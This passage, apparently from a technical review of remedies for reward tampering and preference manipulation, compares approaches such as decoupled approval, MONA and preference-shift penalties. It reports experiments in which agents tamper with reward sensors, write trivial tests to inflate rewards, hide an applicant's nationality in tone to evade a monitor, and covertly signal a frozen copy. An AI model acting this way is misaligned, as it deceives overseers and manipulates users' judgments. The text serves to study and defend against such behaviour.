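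More generally, suppose at most $q$ situations are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent's average loss shrinks to zero over time if it can check each reward either from a situation known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different situations. In the second case, most of the situations must be uncorrupted. They think careful human evaluations in the laboratory could meet the first condition, and stories could meet the second because they describe all sorts of situations and are available almost anywhere.

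Cross-checking works well for the reader's log because several independent copies will expose a false entry. It can also help against the lie about experts if the designer gets evidence from people who know how the filler was produced. But it can fail when the assistant changes the reader's taste. Suppose the designer asks her on ten mornings what filler is worth. She answers 2 on the first morning, before the assistant has done anything, and 9 on the other nine. If the new taste counts as corruption, nine of the ten answers are corrupt and the majority is wrong. The designer could declare the first morning safe and let that answer overrule the rest, but would then always be scoring the assistant by her starting preferences.

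Everitt and colleagues don't claim that their result covers such a case. Their assumption suits faulty sensors, whose errors depend on where the agent is and not on what it asks about. They say irrational people and mistaken evaluations probably call for different assumptions.

One proposed remedy for an agent that can't cross-check is quantilization, which means choosing at random among the options whose observed reward reaches some threshold. In a test on a grid with one corrupt square and some good ones, an ordinary learning agent observed an average reward of 0.92 but earned a true reward of 0.01. Agents that chose at random from the high-scoring squares earned between 0.67 and 0.77 on average, though results varied widely between runs. Quantilization only works when good options are common among the high-scoring ones. The reader's assistant has one honest plan worth 60 and three detours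 worth 81, so it would tamper three times out of four with a threshold of 60, and every time with a higher one.

### Asking about an action that the agent didn't take

Uesato and colleagues apply decoupling to each decision. They use approval as feedback, meaning that a supervisor scores an action by how good it would be overall, including later consequences. The agent then only has to pick the action with the highest approval now. In decoupled approval, each training step goes as follows.

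1. The agent observes the situation.
2. It draws two actions from its policy, independently of each other.
3. It carries out the first action.
4. It asks the supervisor to score the second. The score that reaches the agent may be corrupt because of what the agent has just done.
5. Training uses this score to adjust how likely the second action is in future.

Suppose each morning the assistant either writes a report, which deserves an approval of 6, or alters the log, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score arrives that day. With ordinary approval, altering the log gets 10 and writing a report gets 6, so the assistant learns to tamper. Decoupled approval instead scores an action chosen independently of the one the assistant takes. If the assistant tampers on a share $p$ of mornings, writing a report scores $6+10p$ on average and altering the log scores $10p$. The report scores 6 higher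 whatever $p$ is, so training favours reports.

The proof generalizes this. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the honest approval of action $k$ in situation $s$, and let $c_{s'}$ be the corruption in the situation $s'$ that the agent's real action leads to. The agent receives $\delta(s,k)+c_{s'}$. In the standard training rule, the corruption contributes

$$\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]=0$$

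to the average update, where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\theta$ here stands for its adjustable numbers. The two averages separate because the agent drew its actions independently. The second average is always zero, since the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1 and pushing them all up equally changes nothing. The average update is therefore the same as it would be with honest approval.

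Uesato and colleagues then compared several training methods on the apple task.

| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards, read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that it could not tamper with | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from tampering, so its 6% presumably consists of accidents such as bumping into a block. Decoupled approval reached the same rate. A version based on Q-learning tampered in 12% of episodes, less than half the rate of the same method without decoupling. These results are good evidence about tampering with equipment but much weaker evidence about human judges, because the approval came from a network that the experimenters had trained on the true rewards, and nothing the agent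 did could change how that network evaluated actions.

A lasting change in the judge does not by itself break the guarantee. The proof allows permanent corruption, provided it adds the same amount to the score of every action the agent might ask about. Uesato and colleagues introduce the problem with an assistant that makes its user easier to satisfy, either by disposing her to give high ratings or by giving her preferences that follow simple rules. The guarantee holds if she becomes equally generous to everything, but it fails if she acquires simpler preferences, because some scores will rise more than others. It also fails if she acquires a taste for filler, which adds 7 points to filler and nothing to reports.

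They concede that the assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails when taking an action raises the feedback for questions about that same action. For example, sending people filler would raise the feedback for sending filler if reading it made them like it. They suspect that the method still works if such actions are rare enough, but leave the proof to future work.

Even without the guarantee, the assistant wouldn't get credit on day one for the 9s that filler gets later, because it learns about each action only from her approval of that action. That removes much of the reason to change her taste. But if her taste changes anyway, she will give filler a 9 whenever she is asked about it, and training will shift the assistant towards filler. She may also come to approve of the way it changed her, and training would then reinforce that too.

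The method asks a lot of the judge, too. She has to assess actions whose results she will never see.

### Shorter horizons

The detours in the ten-day example increase the assistant's reward only over a horizon longer than three days, so training it to look no more than three days ahead removes the gain from all of them. Carroll and colleagues prove a related result for a simple case with two states of mind, where the system can change the person once, irreversibly. If she gives a higher average reward after the change, by any margin, then influencing her gets the system more reward once the horizon is long enough. In the ten-day example, the average is 9 after the change and 6 before it.

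By contrast, flattery that lifts today's score from 6 to 8 without lowering later scores benefits the system at every horizon, even one day. If the flattery does lower later scores, a short horizon can make matters worse. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises engagement today but makes users trust the recommendations less. A system that looks one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead avoids it. They report that this was among YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

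The two problems can leave a designer with no good horizon. Suppose one day of flattery adds 2 points but makes the reader warier, so every later score falls by half a point. Flattery then raises the total score at any horizon shorter than five days, and tampering raises it at any horizon longer than three, so both raise it at a horizon of four days.

A short horizon also removes good reasons to plan. An assistant with a three-day horizon has no reason to begin an investigation that will produce an excellent report in a week.

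### Foresight from an overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to keep the short horizon and get the foresight from somebody else. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step $i$ the agent maximizes only

$$r^I_i+r^A_i,$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can approve the first day of a long investigation because she sees where it is likely to lead. But she has to predict the results, and the approval must not depend on how things actually turn out.

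Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that an agent with this objective has no incentive to control any later state or reward. It can still have an incentive to control the present approval, for instance by making a human overseer believe that an action will turn out well.

The researchers tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but very simple tests, which made the second step easy. It got high rewards, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA got lower rewards during training but did better on the held-back tests, although both models had learned from the same feedback.

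In the second setting, the model made loan decisions in two steps. It first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten version alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to pass on nationality through the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor for mentions of nationality found almost nothing to penalize. The MONA model scored about as high as a model could without using nationality.

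The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is the closest to sensor tampering. An agent in a grid must push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees the box go in. An agent with a long horizon blocks the camera with one of the boxes and then pushes both into the hole. An agent with a one-step horizon, guided by approval, does the task as intended.

These experiments support the claim that a short horizon prevents tampering that takes several steps, but they provide less evidence about the effect of approval. In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinarily trained model still hid the nationality in its tone. The approval signal seems to have had little effect in that run.

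The way the overseer forms her approval can also undo the benefit. In another version of the loan experiment, the approval for a summary depended on how well a frozen copy of the model finished the job. The model soon learned to covertly pass the nationality to the frozen copy. A human reader could introduce the same fault by giving her approval after the briefing has begun to change her taste, because her score would partly reflect that change. The designer would have to collect the approval before she reads the briefing, or from someone else.

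Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA can't fix sycophancy when a single flattering reply earns the reward. It also wouldn't stop a single briefing that changed the reader's taste immediately and was rewarded the same evening. Farquhar and colleagues also expect MONA to reduce performance, since an agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't appreciate, and they don't recommend it for present systems.

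*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews methods that limit how strongly an AI system optimizes, and reports that most have not been tested in frontier systems. It describes short-sighted training with approval as a notable exception, but adds that a very powerful agent could still exploit the approval.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. Heath trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict tampering, and used the difference between their outputs as approval. In Heath's reanalysis of the original data, ordinary training led to tampering in 91.5% of cases, while MONA with perfect approval led to no tampering and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9%. Heath's best agent with learned approval also never tampered, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time.

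The absence of tampering is weak evidence that a learned overseer prevents it. Blocking the camera and pushing two boxes is harder than pushing one, and an agent that usually fails to push one may not have learned enough to tamper. Heath's runs used between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath attributes the poor results to too little optimization. Longer runs would show whether a competent agent with a learned overseer tampers.

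### A new agent for every round

Developers can also separate influence from reward by having people compare one agent's answers and using their choices to train a new agent from scratch. If the first agent leads people to prefer filler, its successor gets the higher scores. Anthropic trained an early assistant this way, though to get better data on high-quality answers rather than to prevent tampering.

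The separation has to be strict. If the developer replaces the briefing assistant every five days but lets the reader's daily scores count for the agent she is using, a detour on the first day brings the agent's total to 36 by the fifth, compared with 30 for honest reports. Tampering stops being the higher-scoring choice only if nobody scores an agent that has influenced them. This rules out much useful interaction, such as an assistant asking a question, getting an answer and improving its work the same afternoon.

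Influence can also build up over many rounds without any agent seeking it. A developer might try two training recipes and keep the one whose users give the higher total score after ten days. One recipe produces agents that write honest reports, which score 60. The other happens to produce agents that leave their users with a taste for filler, and these score 81. The developer keeps the second recipe and perhaps tries variations on it. The developer has then selected for agents that change their judges, even though no agent gained anything by doing so.

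The data can also carry influence forward. In the keyword experiment by Hahm and colleagues, honest choices alone taught a reward model to favour a word that did not improve answers. A new agent trained on such a record would inherit the old agent's bias. It is unclear how strong this effect would be for persuasion, since the argument rests on how selection works rather than on a measured case.

### Judges who haven't met the assistant

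If the assistant may have influenced its reader, the designer could ask somebody else to rate its work. An editor who knows that no expert checks the filler will give it a 2, whatever the assistant has told the reader. Outside judges are therefore a good defence against false beliefs, as long as they can check the facts.

A judge who has never used the system before can still misjudge its work. In the study by Wen and colleagues, students with no history with the model accepted more of its faulty programs after its training, because the programs themselves misled them. An outside judge also needs time, evidence from other sources and preferably no contact with the assistant's own account of its work.

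Outside judges have a different problem when the ratings depend on taste. A second thermometer can correct the first because both measure the same room, but a second reader who gives filler a 2 is expressing her own taste, not the first reader's. If she also gives poetry a 2, that is no reason to stop sending poems to someone who loves them. The designer could look for judges whose tastes match those the first reader had at the start, but then the assistant would serve those starting preferences and risk holding the first reader to them.

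Outside judges can still help establish how the reader's taste changed. They can examine whether the assistant hid its aims, withheld alternatives or ignored a request to stop. They don't need to share her taste to do this, and their evidence about the assistant's methods would leave her the authority on what she likes.

### Penalizing changes in preference

The most direct remedy is to measure how much a system changes people's preferences and penalize the system for it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) proposes this, using past data to predict how users' preferences would respond to a system's recommendations.

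In the ten-day example, a daily penalty for changed taste works better than a one-time penalty, because the gains from filler can always outweigh a one-time penalty over a long enough horizon. Suppose the assistant loses $\lambda$ points a day for every point by which the reader's score for filler has moved. After the detour her score has moved by 7, so each day of filler is worth $9-7\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is at least $3/7$, that is no more than the 6 points for an honest report, and the assistant never gains by taking the detour. The penalty also blocks the poetry course, because it applies equally to both changes.

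The penalty needs a baseline against which to measure a shift in preferences. The obvious one is the reader's taste on day one. Another is the taste she would have had without the assistant. Carroll and colleagues (2024) use this second baseline to define influence. Under their definition, a system influences someone if her preferences develop differently from how they would have developed if it had done nothing.

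These baselines can give opposite answers. Suppose again that the reader, left alone, would start giving filler a 5 on day six. One assistant writes such interesting reports that she keeps giving filler a 2. It has caused no shift from her starting taste, but it has caused a shift of 3 points a day for five days, or 15 in total, from what would have happened without it. A second assistant lets her drift, so its total is 15 against her starting taste and 0 against what would have happened without it. The designer's choice of baseline therefore determines which assistant is penalized.

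Nobody can observe what a user of a system would have wanted without it. A control group can show the system's average effect, but not whether this reader would have tired of reports without it. The designer also has to decide what counts as doing nothing, which is as hard as choosing a safe policy. Carroll and colleagues also considered a stricter rule that forbids any departure from how a person's preferences would naturally develop. In most of their examples, the only policy that satisfied this rule was to do nothing.

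The prediction can't draw on past data for a kind of manipulation that nobody has tried, and collecting new data would mean trying it on people. An agent trained against the prediction would also have an incentive to find changes that the prediction misses, as the apple-collecting agent did with the tampering detector.

### The remedies compared

The table compares these remedies with those that change which preferences are used to score the agent. An entry marked "proved" is supported by a mathematical result under stated assumptions, one marked "tested" by an experiment with artificial agents, and one marked "argued" by reasoning or worked examples.

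| Remedy | Altering the log | Creating a false belief | Changing a preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring by present preferences, ignoring later changes | Removes the gain (proved) | Removes the gain (argued) | Removes only the direct gain (argued) |
| Learning a fact that the agent can't change | Works if the agent reads the evidence correctly (proved) | Same condition (proved) | Fails if the fact is her taste on each day |
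| Scoring by what she would have wanted anyway | Removes the gain (proved; tested in a small grid) | Removes the gain (argued) | Removes only the direct gain (argued) |
| Cutting the path through the person | Works if the log counts as delicate (argued) | Works if beliefs count as delicate (argued) | Works if tastes are also stable (argued) |
| Rewards based on the agent's own beliefs | Removes the gain (argued) | Removes the gain (argued) | Fails |
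| Agreement of every possible self | Poorly suited to machines | May permit only inaction (argued) | May permit only inaction (argued) |
| Isolation | Works while the locks hold (argued) | Fails | Fails |
| Cross-checks from other situations | Work if enough sources are sound (proved) | Same condition (argued) | Fail after a lasting change |
| Decoupled approval | Works if tampering raises all scores equally (proved, tested) | Works only if the lie does so (proved) | Covers general generosity (proved), but not a taste for one thing |
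| Short horizon with far-sighted approval | Removes the gain from tampering over several steps (proved, tested) | Stops slow deception, but not immediate flattery (argued) | Stops slow changes, but not immediate ones (argued) |
| A new agent for every round | Removes one agent's gain (argued) | Same, but selection may favour persuasion (argued) | Same, but selection may favour persuasion (argued) |
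| Outside judges | Don't protect the log | Work if they can check the facts (argued) | Can assess the method, but not overrule the taste (argued) |
| Penalties for preference shifts | Don't protect the log | Work only if the estimate includes beliefs | Depend on the baseline and the estimate |
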